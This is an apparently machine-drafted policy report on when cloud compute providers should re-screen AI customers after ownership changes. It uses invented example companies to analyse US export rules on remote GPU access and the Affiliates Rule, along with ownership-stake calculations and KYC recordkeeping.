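# Changes of company ownership as a trigger for re-checking cloud compute customers

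## How buying an approved company carries its cloud access to a new owner

Cloud compute providers rent out computing power. Companies that train or operate large AI models mostly rent GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of this work), and a big customer may rent thousands at a time. Export controls, sanctions and a provider's own policies rule out some customers, so the provider has reason to find out who each customer is and who owns or controls it. This is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

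Most proposals rely mainly on a signup check, which the provider makes once, before the customer gets access. But when a company is sold, its new owner gets its cloud account too. Re-screening means repeating the know-your-customer (KYC) check on a customer the provider has already approved. An ownership-change trigger is a rule that starts re-screening when there is evidence that the customer's owners or controllers have changed.

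### What a signup check collects

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects banks to verify who a client is, identify the people who ultimately own it and understand what the relationship is for, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). Microsoft had already called for something similar for AI computing when Egan and Heim proposed a detailed scheme for US cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They were responding to a gap in export controls. Chinese buyers could not import the most advanced AI chips but could use them over the internet, and no law required US providers to verify their customers. Egan and Heim wanted to check only the heaviest users, starting at roughly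 the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.

Their list of what a provider might collect begins with the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors, senior managers, articles of association and a tax number or similar identifier. For key staff and every owner behind the company, it adds full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. The provider then checks all this against government registries and asks in broad terms what the computing is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a shorter version of much the same list.

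A provider that carefully checks who owns a customer knows who owned the customer on the day of the check. The owners can change the next day without anything changing in the provider's systems.

### Why the account survives the sale

A company is a legal person, and it remains the same legal person when its shares are sold. The cloud account belongs to the company, so after a sale the company keeps its name, company number, contract with the provider, payment record and GPU quota (the number of GPUs that the provider lets the account use). Nobody has to transfer the account or, unless the contract says otherwise, ask the provider for permission.

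If a buyer takes a company's staff, software and cloud contract without buying the company itself, the contract has to move to a different legal entity, and the provider would normally have to agree to the transfer. A buyer who would rather avoid a signup check therefore has a reason to buy the company's shares instead.

### Alder and Birch

Alder Ltd and Birch LLC are invented customers. Alder Ltd is an English company owned by a Delaware holding company, which two founders own 60/40. The holding company is an LLC (limited liability company), a common American form whose owners hold membership interests instead of shares. Birch LLC is also a Delaware company, but its two founders own it directly, again 60/40. A cloud provider has checked both customers, found nothing wrong and approved each for 1,000 H100s, which are Nvidia GPUs for AI work, in a data centre in Norway.

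```
 Founder A    Founder B         Founder C    Founder D
    60%          40%               60%          40%
      \          /                   \          /
   Alder's holding LLC                \        /
       (Delaware)                      \      /
           |                            \    /
       Alder Ltd                      Birch LLC
       (England)                      (Delaware)
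           |                              |
    1,000 H100 GPUs                1,000 H100 GPUs
       in Norway                      in Norway
```

The legal owner is the person or company recorded as holding the shares. For Alder Ltd that is the holding LLC, and for Birch it is the two founders. A beneficial owner is an individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. Egan and Heim use the definition from FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which covers any individual who directly or indirectly exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. All four founders qualify. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. For Alder that is the holding LLC, while Birch has no parent and is at the top of its own chain.

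An indirect stake is the product of the ownership shares along the chain. Founder B owns 40 percent of an LLC that owns all of Alder, so his indirect stake in Alder is 40 percent. If the LLC owned only 60 percent of Alder, his stake would be 0.40 × 0.60 = 24 percent, one point below the 25 percent threshold. A provider that applied the definition literally would then leave him off its list unless he also had substantial control.

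Alder's holding LLC is a shell company, meaning it does no business of its own. Founders set up such companies for legitimate tax and liability reasons. A front company acts for someone it does not disclose, and it is hard to spot because it often has a real business with staff and customers. A nominee holds shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf. If founder D were a nominee, the chart would look the same, but the 40 percent would really belong to someone who does not appear on it.

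Now a group headquartered in China buys Alder's holding LLC and Birch LLC. Both accounts stay open. The provider's signup file compares with the facts on the following day like this:

| Item in the signup file | Alder Ltd after the sale | Birch LLC after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Name, company number, legal form | Same | Same |
| Contract, payment record, GPU quota | Same | Same |
| Directors and managers | Same, if the buyer keeps them | Same, if the buyer keeps them |
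| Legal owner | Same: the holding LLC | New: a company in the Chinese group |
| Beneficial owners | New | New |
| Ultimate parent | New: the top company of the Chinese group | New: the top company of the Chinese group |

Anyone who looks up Birch's legal owner will find a new name, but Alder Ltd's shares are still held by the same Delaware LLC. Alder's change of ownership is visible only one level higher. The size of the accounts also matters, because the US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for large-scale access by companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

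### The forms a change of owner can take

Birch's sale is the simple case, in which the founders sell their own interests in the customer. Ownership can change in much the same way without either founder selling anything. If Birch has 100 units outstanding and issues 150 new ones to an investor, the investor ends up with 60 percent and the founders with 24 and 16 percent. Both founders are then below the 25 percent line, although each still holds as many units as at signup.

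In Alder's case, the buyer purchases a company above the customer in the ownership chain. A longer chain gives the buyer more such companies to choose from. The further up the sale happens, the less it shows in the customer's own records, and the employee who manages the cloud account may not know about it.

A buyer can also acquire a company gradually. Suppose the Chinese group had first bought 20 points of founder C's 60. The split would be 40/40/20, with no new owner to report under the 25 percent test. A year later the group buys another 10 points, making the split 30/40/30, and the person behind its stake now counts as a beneficial owner. Another 21 points make it 9/40/51 and give the group a majority. Before a provider can write a trigger, it has to decide what size of stake counts as a change of ownership. It also has to decide whether to add up small purchases, because none of these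 three looks like the sale of a company.

Control can change without a share sale. Birch's founders might borrow money from the Chinese group and, as a condition of the loan, rewrite the company's operating agreement so that a manager chosen by the lender makes all the important decisions. The founders would still own 60 and 40 percent of the company. A voting agreement among shareholders, or an option that can be exercised at any time, can have a similar effect. FinCEN's definition covers some of these cases through its wording on substantial control, but a provider that records only ownership percentages will miss the change in control.

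A re-check triggered by a change of ownership would not happen if the existing owner lends the account to someone else or resells GPU time, because the outsider gets the computing power while Alder and Birch still belong to their founders. Egan and Heim handle these cases separately, by having the provider look into sublessors where relevant.

### What the proposals ask for after signup

Egan and Heim's list of obligations for cloud providers includes ongoing monitoring, which is a separate obligation in the banking rules they took as a model. They mostly want providers to monitor use. A provider should notice when a customer buys much more computing than its project called for, or when its pattern of use does not fit the stated purpose, for instance when it trains models after declaring that it would only run finished ones. A new owner who trained models on Birch's 1,000 GPUs much as the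 founders did would trigger neither warning. He might still be detected, because Egan and Heim's signs of high risk include internet addresses in a country of concern and large data flows to or from one. They also worry about shell companies and suggest that a government team could run spot checks. They do not list a sale of the customer among the events to watch for.

Heim and Egan's later comment to the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), goes a little further. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) lists continuous verification of users' identity as one advantage of controlling cloud access rather than chips. A chip seller loses control of the chips once they ship, whereas a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any stage. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, are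 writing about companies that export chips and screen the buyer before shipment when they say that enhanced KYC "cannot be used as an ongoing monitoring tool". A cloud provider keeps the chips and continues to bill the customer, so it can repeat the check.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggests spot checks for less risky activities, including after a suspicious event, and continuous monitoring of the customer's records for riskier ones. For the hardest cases it points to banks' enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a beneficial owner. A share sale could easily count as an event that calls for a spot check. But the grounds the paper names for a closer look are a history of non-compliance and a place on a government restriction list, and neither would flag a newly bought Alder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)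 adds usage logs tied to each customer's identity, and inspections in which regulators review the provider's KYC records. An inspector would find Birch's file complete and properly verified, even if it had been out of date since a sale two years earlier.

The idea of re-checking customers after signup is as old as the proposals themselves, but they mostly don't specify what should trigger a new check. A change of ownership is one possible trigger.

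### Whether anyone has used this route

Buying an approved cloud customer to gain access to its GPUs is plausible, but a targeted web search found no documented case of it. The search was narrow, and a buyer with this purpose would be unlikely to disclose it, so such a purchase may still have happened.

Avellar and Grunewald mention the possibility in passing, expecting that sophisticated actors could "establish or acquire front companies" whose declared business would justify heavy use of computing power, but they give no example. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced how restricted Nvidia chips reach China and found purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and India, and opaque corporate ownership. Its ownership case, a Singapore company called Megaspeed that imports Nvidia hardware, comes closest to the purchase of an approved company.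 Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed's previous owner sold it to a Singaporean shell company in November 2023, but that was four days before Nvidia approved it as a cloud partner.

A fairly good explanation for the lack of cases is that until very recently nobody needed to buy a company to get its cloud access. *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, by Osawa and Holmes, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering to rent Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese firms in data centres outside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs through a Malaysian operator, and Nvidia had no objection. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the legal position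 of such rentals before November 2026 as "less settled". BIS now holds that its rules have forbidden them since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some sarcasm. Whether or not BIS is right, a Chinese company that could rent GPUs openly had little reason to buy a British or American one for its quota. The November rule removes much of that ease, so the record from before it is a poor guide to what buyers will do next.

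Buying a company to get computing power is expensive, requires lawyers and takes months. Someone who only wants GPUs may find it cheaper to set up a new company and try to get it through a signup check. But an existing customer already has an approval, a payment record and a quota that a newcomer might wait a long time for. If these are worth less than the purchase price, acquisitions made for cloud access will stay rare.

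An ordinary takeover can transfer cloud access even when the buyer isn't seeking it. A Chinese group might buy Alder for its engineers or its customers and give no thought to the GPUs in Norway until someone asks who is paying for them. Whether or not the buyer wanted the GPUs, the provider would have a customer whose ultimate parent it has never checked.

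## Which changes of owner matter under US export rules

A change in a customer's ownership can matter to a provider under two US export rules. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Affiliates Rule, which the export-control agency BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027, is based on the share of the customer held by owners on US restriction lists. The same purchase can matter under one rule but not the other, and the result sometimes differs between Alder and Birch.

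### The licence requirement for remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export-control rules. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

Section 744.24 requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the company doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of chips' computing power. A company is a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargoes. National Law Review counts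 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so a Chinese retailer could not use it to train a chatbot on Birch's GPUs.

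When a group headquartered in China buys Alder's holding LLC and Birch LLC, both customers meet the headquarters test because their ultimate parent is now Chinese, even though Alder is still run from England and Birch from the United States. The result is the same whether the group owns a customer directly, as with Birch, or through a Delaware company, as with Alder. Whether the provider then needs a licence depends on how much computing power the customers can use.

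### Counting to 12,000,000

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. This operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and it makes up most of what a chip does when it trains a neural network. An H100 can do about 494.75 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

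Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. For Birch's 1,000 H100s it is 15,832,000, well over the threshold. With 757 H100s Birch would have 11,984,824 and stay below it, and with 758 it would have 12,000,656 and cross it. National Law Review made the same estimate for other hardware:

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
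| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold applies to the access a data centre gives restricted-country companies, whatever the data centre's size. A site with 100,000 GPUs could keep a Chinese-owned Birch as a customer using 700 H100s without a licence under this section, if it had no other such customers. The provider could not avoid the licence requirement by splitting 1,000 GPUs between Norway and Sweden if the two sites work as one system. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) quotes the definition of "linked data centers", which covers sites whose network lets them share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole".

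The rules are less clear when several customers each stay under the threshold. Suppose Alder and Birch had only 400 H100s each when the Chinese group bought them. Each would have 6,332,800 TPP, and together they would have 12,665,600. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS has not clearly settled whether a provider must add up the access of separate restricted customers. A cautious provider would add them up here, since both now belong to one group. But it can do so only if it knows they have the same owner, and they were unrelated when they signed up.

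### How a share sale becomes a transfer of chips

When the Chinese group buys Alder's holding LLC, the GPUs stay in the same racks in Norway, with the same operator. The sale still matters under US export rules because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence just as a shipment would.

In Alder's case, the supplier lawfully exported the GPUs to a data centre in Norway that had no restricted-country customers. Once the Chinese group buys the LLC, the data centre is providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The data centre's owner or operator then has to obtain a licence, even if it played no part in the original export. The BIS preamble describes a data centre that "starts providing" computing power to such companies after the export. The phrase more naturally describes a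 new customer, but it also fits an existing customer with a new Chinese parent.

The licence requirement depends on knowledge. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided the facts. A provider whose file names the two founders, and which has seen no sign of a sale, probably doesn't have knowledge on the day the LLC is sold. If an account manager later reads the buyer's press release, the provider does have knowledge. But the requirement applies only if the provider has that knowledge at the time of the transaction, and it isn't clear whether the transfer happens once, on the day of the sale, or continues for as long as Alder uses the GPUs. A provider that learned of the sale late and kept serving Alder would be taking the risk that the transfer is ongoing.

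BIS allowed a transition period for data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule came out. To continue, they must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a pending application is not enough. The firm also notes that BIS does not expressly define "significant volume" in this provision, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 threshold.

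This transition helps little with future changes of owner. If the Chinese group had bought Alder in August 2026, the provider would have until 17 February to get a licence. If the group buys Alder in January 2027, the 90 days don't apply, because the provider had no Chinese-owned customer when the rule came out. It would need the licence before giving the new owner access, which is hard to arrange if it learns of the sale only afterwards.

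### What a provider has to know about owners

BIS expects companies to find out more about ownership than the licence test itself requires. Under Note 3 to the new section, an exporter that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the foreign data centre's KYC checks. Those checks must cover whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) by persons who are located or headquartered in a restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is.

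The wording sets no minimum stake, whereas the cloud-customer rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 had a 25 percent threshold. Suppose a resident of Shanghai buys 10 percent of Birch from founder D. The provider should be able to report this, because a person located in a restricted country now owns part of its customer. But Birch still has no Chinese parent company, so the purchase alone does not create a licence requirement.

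BIS says in the preamble that it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Chinese group could move its AI laboratory into a new Singapore company and give the shares to the group's shareholders. The laboratory would then have its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company in China, but the same people would still own it. Checking direct and indirect ownership would reveal the Chinese shareholders, whom a check of headquarters alone would miss.

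Such shareholders don't by themselves meet the licence test, so it is harder to say what a provider should do after finding them. They are a reason to look at who controls the company and whom it works for. Holland & Knight reads "ultimate parent" in Note 3 broadly, to include control as well as ownership. On that reading, a Chinese lender that picked Birch's manager might count as Birch's parent even though the founders still owned every unit.

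The words "to or for" also matter for minority stakes. According to the preamble, the licence requirement extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides them to such a company. If a Chinese company bought 20 percent of Alder and then hired it to train a model on the 1,000 GPUs in Norway, the stake would not make Alder a restricted-country company, but the training contract could still require a licence. A new minority owner is therefore a good reason to ask what the customer is now using its GPUs for.

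### When the provider cannot answer

Suppose a server maker wants to sell the Norwegian data centre another thousand GPUs and asks who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS treats this as a red flag. The server maker is then presumed to know that the chips are going to a prohibited use, unless it resolves the matter before shipping. This presumption applies whether or not any customer has a Chinese owner. Steptoe reads it as also applying to the data centre when its customers withhold information.

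This gives cloud providers a commercial reason to track who owns their customers, since those that can't identify the owners may have trouble buying chips. Suppliers must also tell a data centre that any later change to a prohibited use needs BIS authorisation, according to National Law Review, and keep records of its customer checks.

A file that is complete but out of date is a harder case. The data centre can hand over Alder's signup documents, with both founders' names and passports, and the server maker may see no gap in them. Whether these documents contain "sufficient" information depends on how recent BIS expects them to be. The server maker can hardly rely on them if it has read that Alder was sold. If it hasn't heard about the sale, the presumption may never apply, even though the founders no longer own the company.

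### The location of the data centre

If Birch's 1,000 GPUs were in Virginia instead of Norway, the remote access rule would not apply to them. National Law Review explains that section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips installed in a US data centre have not left the United States. The Chinese group could buy Birch and keep using the GPUs without a licence under this section. Other law, such as sanctions on a particular buyer, might still prevent this, as might the provider's own contract or policy.

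Since 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now says that this covers chips in a data centre abroad if such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with primary meaning more than 50 percent of total compute. It also covers chips that such a company buys directly or indirectly.

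The primary-user test depends on the customer's share of the data centre, and BIS's wording sets no minimum amount of computing power. If Alder uses 1,000 GPUs at a site with 20,000, it uses 5 percent of the site and is far from being the primary user. At a site with 1,800, it uses about 56 percent. At a site with 100 GPUs, a Chinese-owned Alder using 60 of them would have 949,920 TPP, about a twelfth of the threshold in section 744.24, and would still be the primary user. Smaller providers with one dominant customer therefore have the most reason to watch who owns that customer. Steptoe sees a possible problem with bare-metal rentals, in which a Chinese customer has whole physical servers to itself.

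A buyer from an unrestricted country can matter too. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but it excludes recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the supplier files monthly reports. If Alder ran its own servers in Malaysia and a French group bought its US-headquartered holding LLC, Alder would lose its US ultimate parent, and its supplier could not use the exclusion for the next shipment. Birch would keep the exclusion under a French owner as long as its own headquarters stayed in the United States.

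### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule applies to particular owners rather than countries. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations to which companies may not export many US goods without a licence. Before the rule, a subsidiary of a listed company escaped these restrictions if it was legally distinct from its parent. The rule, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, automatically extends the restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed entities.

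Under the BIS 50 percent rule, direct and indirect stakes both count, and the stakes of several listed owners are added together. BIS applies the same approach to its Military End-User List and to some of the people and companies under Treasury sanctions. The rule covers only entities outside the United States (Winston & Strawn, *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule*, 2025).

Suppose two Chinese companies on the Entity List buy into Alder and Birch. One buys 30 percent of each company from the founder with the larger stake, and the other buys 20 percent of each from the founder with the smaller stake. The founders keep 30 and 20 percent. In Alder's case, the buyers acquire interests in its holding LLC, which owns all of Alder Ltd.

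```
 Founder A    Founder B    Listed company 1    Listed company 2
    30%          20%             30%                 20%
      \            \              /                  /
       \            \            /                  /
                Alder's holding LLC (Delaware)
                             |
                           100%
                             |
                     Alder Ltd (England)
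```

Neither listed company owns close to 50 percent of Alder Ltd alone, but together they own exactly 50 percent, which is enough. The rule would therefore cover Alder, which is outside the United States. Birch's ownership is split in the same proportions between its own two founders and the two listed companies, but the rule would not cover Birch because it is a Delaware company. If listed company 2 had bought 19 percent of Alder instead of 20, the two companies would own 49 percent together and the rule would not cover Alder.

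The LLC between Alder Ltd and its listed owners is American, so the rule does not cover the LLC. The wording on indirect ownership suggests that the rule still covers Alder Ltd, but a provider would want legal advice before relying on either answer.

A listed company's stake in a customer can matter even below 50 percent. BIS treats a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or shared board members, as a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). An exporter that can't work out the percentages has to apply for a licence, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025).

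The rule is also harsher than the remote access rule on an exporter that doesn't know who owns its customer. According to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025), liability is strict, so such an exporter can still break the rule, although its knowledge affects the penalty. The same article counts over 3,000 organisations named on the Entity and Military End-User Lists and estimates that the rule raised the total under restriction well into the tens of thousands. The government's combined screening list does not name the added affiliates, so a search for Alder's name would find nothing.

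It is uncertain whether the rule would stop Alder from renting GPUs. The rule extends restrictions on goods, software and technology, and BIS has long held that renting out computing power involves exporting none of these. The rule would clearly matter if the provider shipped servers to Alder. For remote access, BIS might argue that giving a new user access to installed chips amounts to transferring the chips. It now argues this under section 744.24, but that is a different rule.

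The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. It took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November 2026, extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. If BIS does not extend it again, Alder could come under restrictions on that date without any change in its ownership. A provider that waits until the rule returns to look for listed owners would have to check all its customers at once.

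### Adding up stakes along a chain

There are two ways to measure a stake that a listed company holds through another company. Multiplying the stakes along the chain, as in the first section, gives the share of the customer that ultimately belongs to an owner. Under the Affiliates Rule, the exporter instead checks each company in the chain in turn. If restricted owners together hold at least 50 percent of a company, that company counts as restricted, and its whole stake in the next company counts toward the 50 percent there.

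Suppose founder A sells his 60 percent of Alder's holding LLC to a Singapore company that is half owned by a listed Chinese company. Ownership is tested tier by tier, so the Singapore company is restricted because a listed company owns 50 percent of it. Alder is then restricted too, because the Singapore company owns 60 percent of the LLC, which owns all of Alder. This is true even though multiplying the stakes gives the listed company only 0.50 × 0.60 = 30 percent of Alder, which is below the 50 percent threshold.

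Multiplying and adding stakes can also give a total above 50 percent for a company the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the listed company buys 30 percent of Alder directly and owns 45 percent of a Singapore company that holds the other 70 percent. Multiplying and adding gives it 30 + 0.45 × 70 = 61.5 percent of Alder. But the Singapore company is not restricted, because the listed company owns less than 50 percent of it, so its stake in Alder doesn't count. Only the direct 30 percent counts, so the rule doesn't cover Alder.

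| Listed company's holdings | Stake in Alder by multiplying | Restricted owners' stake, tier by tier | Does the rule cover Alder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of a Singapore company that owns 60% of the LLC | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 30% of the LLC, and 45% of a Singapore company that owns the other 70% | 61.5% | 30% | No, but a red flag |

These results assume that percentages pass down a chain of ownership as they do under the 50 percent rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. Winston & Strawn says they do. Mondaq's *BIS Publishes 50% 'Affiliates Rule'* (2025) agrees that companies restricted only through their owners pass the restriction on, but says BIS combines stakes in a materially different way from OFAC. For a difficult structure, the examples BIS published with the rule are a safer guide than an analogy with sanctions.

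A provider needs to record the percentage owned at every link of the chain, because an entry such as "listed company: 30 percent of Alder" is not enough on its own to tell whether the rule applies.

### Alder and Birch under each test

The table assumes that each customer keeps its 1,000 H100s in Norway and that the Affiliates Rule is in force. In the full-purchase case, the buyer is a Chinese group that is not on any list.

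| Test | Alder, full purchase | Birch, full purchase | Alder, listed stakes of 30% and 20% | Birch, listed stakes of 30% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for remote access (section 744.24) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Ownership to report under Note 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affiliates Rule | No | No | Yes | No |

The answers on remote access for the smaller stakes are "probably not" because the founders still own half of each company and no Chinese company sits above it. On Holland & Knight's reading, the answers would change if the two listed companies had agreed to vote together and could choose the managers. They would also change if either customer was training models for its new owners. If the Chinese group in the full purchase were on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would cover Alder but still not Birch.

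### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's position on cloud computing used to be nearly the opposite of its present one. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider ships no goods, software or technology to its customer.

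WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had called for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to AI chips, which suggests that it thought it needed the power. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. Agencies also seem to have disagreed with each other. WilmerHale infers this from BIS's (2026) announcement that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

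BIS's best answer is that it is regulating chips rather than a service. The chips in Norway came from the United States or depend on US technology, and the EAR already controls what their holders may do with them after export. On this view, letting a Chinese-owned company use them is a new use of controlled goods. The argument is reasonable for a data centre that gives one customer most of its GPUs, but weaker when the provider has only kept serving a company whose ownership changed.

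BIS's claim about the past is weaker. In the preamble, BIS says that the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to restricted-country companies as recipients or end users, and that companies should voluntarily disclose violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Wiley says that before the November rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving such remote access. The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, but few providers would have inferred that reading from the advisory opinions.

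A provider can't wait for a court to settle this, because the rule applies in the meantime. BIS's claim also makes past sales of customer companies relevant. If a Chinese group bought Alder in 2024 and Alder has since used most of a small data centre, BIS may consider that the provider needed a licence for chips it added there for Alder after the sale. The provider would have to find out when the sale happened and how much of the site Alder was using before its lawyers could advise on whether to disclose.

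## Recording owners at signup and requiring customers to report changes

A provider can recognise a change of owner only by comparing the owners it learns about now with those it recorded earlier. Suppose it finds out in 2027 that a Singapore company holds 20 percent of Birch LLC. If the signup file lists founders C and D as owning 60 and 40 percent, the Singapore company probably bought its stake after signup. If the file shows only that Birch passed its check, the provider can't tell whether the Singapore company bought in last month or was already an owner at signup.

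### The record to keep on each customer

The record starts with the company's legal name, the register that lists it and its number there. Companies change their names, and two companies in different countries can have the same name, but a company keeps its registration number when its shares change hands. Some companies also have a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code used across countries.

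Next come the owners, with the percentage at every link up to the ultimate parent, and the country where that parent has its headquarters. The record also needs anyone who controls the company without holding shares, such as a lender who can choose the manager. Each entry needs a source and a date. Alder's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source | True as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Alder Ltd | UK company register | 2 March 2026 |
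| Register and number | Companies House, with Alder's company number | UK company register | 2 March 2026 |
| LEI | None | Search of the LEI database | 2 March 2026 |
| Legal owner | Holding LLC, 100% | Alder's own list of shareholders | 27 February 2026 |
| Owners of the holding LLC | Founder A 60%, founder B 40% | The LLC's operating agreement | 14 August 2025 |
| Ultimate parent and headquarters | Holding LLC, United States | Founders' signed statement | 2 March 2026 |
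| Controllers without shares | None declared | Founders' signed statement | 2 March 2026 |

The entry for the holding LLC's owners is the weakest. The provider collected the operating agreement in March 2026, but the agreement shows who owned the LLC in August 2025. If the file gave only the collection date, it would seem to rule out a sale in the autumn of 2025. The provider can cover the months since August by having the founders sign a statement that the agreement is still current.

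The source of an ownership figure matters when a later document contradicts it. If the signup record gives founder B 40 percent and a later document gives him 35, he may have sold 5 percent of the company, or the original figure may have been wrong. A sale is more likely if the original figure came from an operating agreement, but either explanation is plausible if he typed it into a web form.

The provider should also record stakes that are too small to trigger a re-screening. If it records only owners with 25 percent or more, it will miss the Chinese group's first purchase, a 20 percent stake from founder C. Recording every stake of 5 percent or more would catch that purchase, with little extra work for a company with two founders. The record also helps with chip purchases, because suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted-country companies, according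 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US government came close to requiring a version of this record. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The concern was foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. A 2021 executive order called for the identity checks, and a 2023 order added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

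Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme. For a foreign company, the provider would have collected its name, its main place of business, the country under whose law it was formed, the places from which it would use the service, and the names of its beneficial owners. The provider would also have collected payment details, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

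Before opening an account, the provider would have had to verify the identities of the foreign customer and its beneficial owners, through documents or other means, to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Its programme would also have had to state when it would refuse an account, restrict or monitor one while checks continued, or close one after checks failed. The provider would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

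Commerce defined a beneficial owner much as FinCEN does, as an individual with substantial control or a stake of at least 25 percent, and asked for public comment on what substantial control should mean. Because the definition covers only individuals, the minimum data would not have included the ultimate parent or the ownership percentages. If the Chinese group that buys Birch is a listed company whose largest shareholder has 15 percent, nobody would hold 25 percent of Birch through the group, and the file might name only a manager with substantial control. A provider that stored only this data could not apply the November 2026 licence test, which depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

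### What the proposal required after signup

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that each provider's programme require customers to report any beneficial owner they added to an account. The programme would also include periodic re-verification of the information customers had supplied. A separate section of the proposal, on the form that providers would file with Commerce, described the reporting requirement more broadly, as covering any change in the customer's ownership, including the removal of a beneficial owner.

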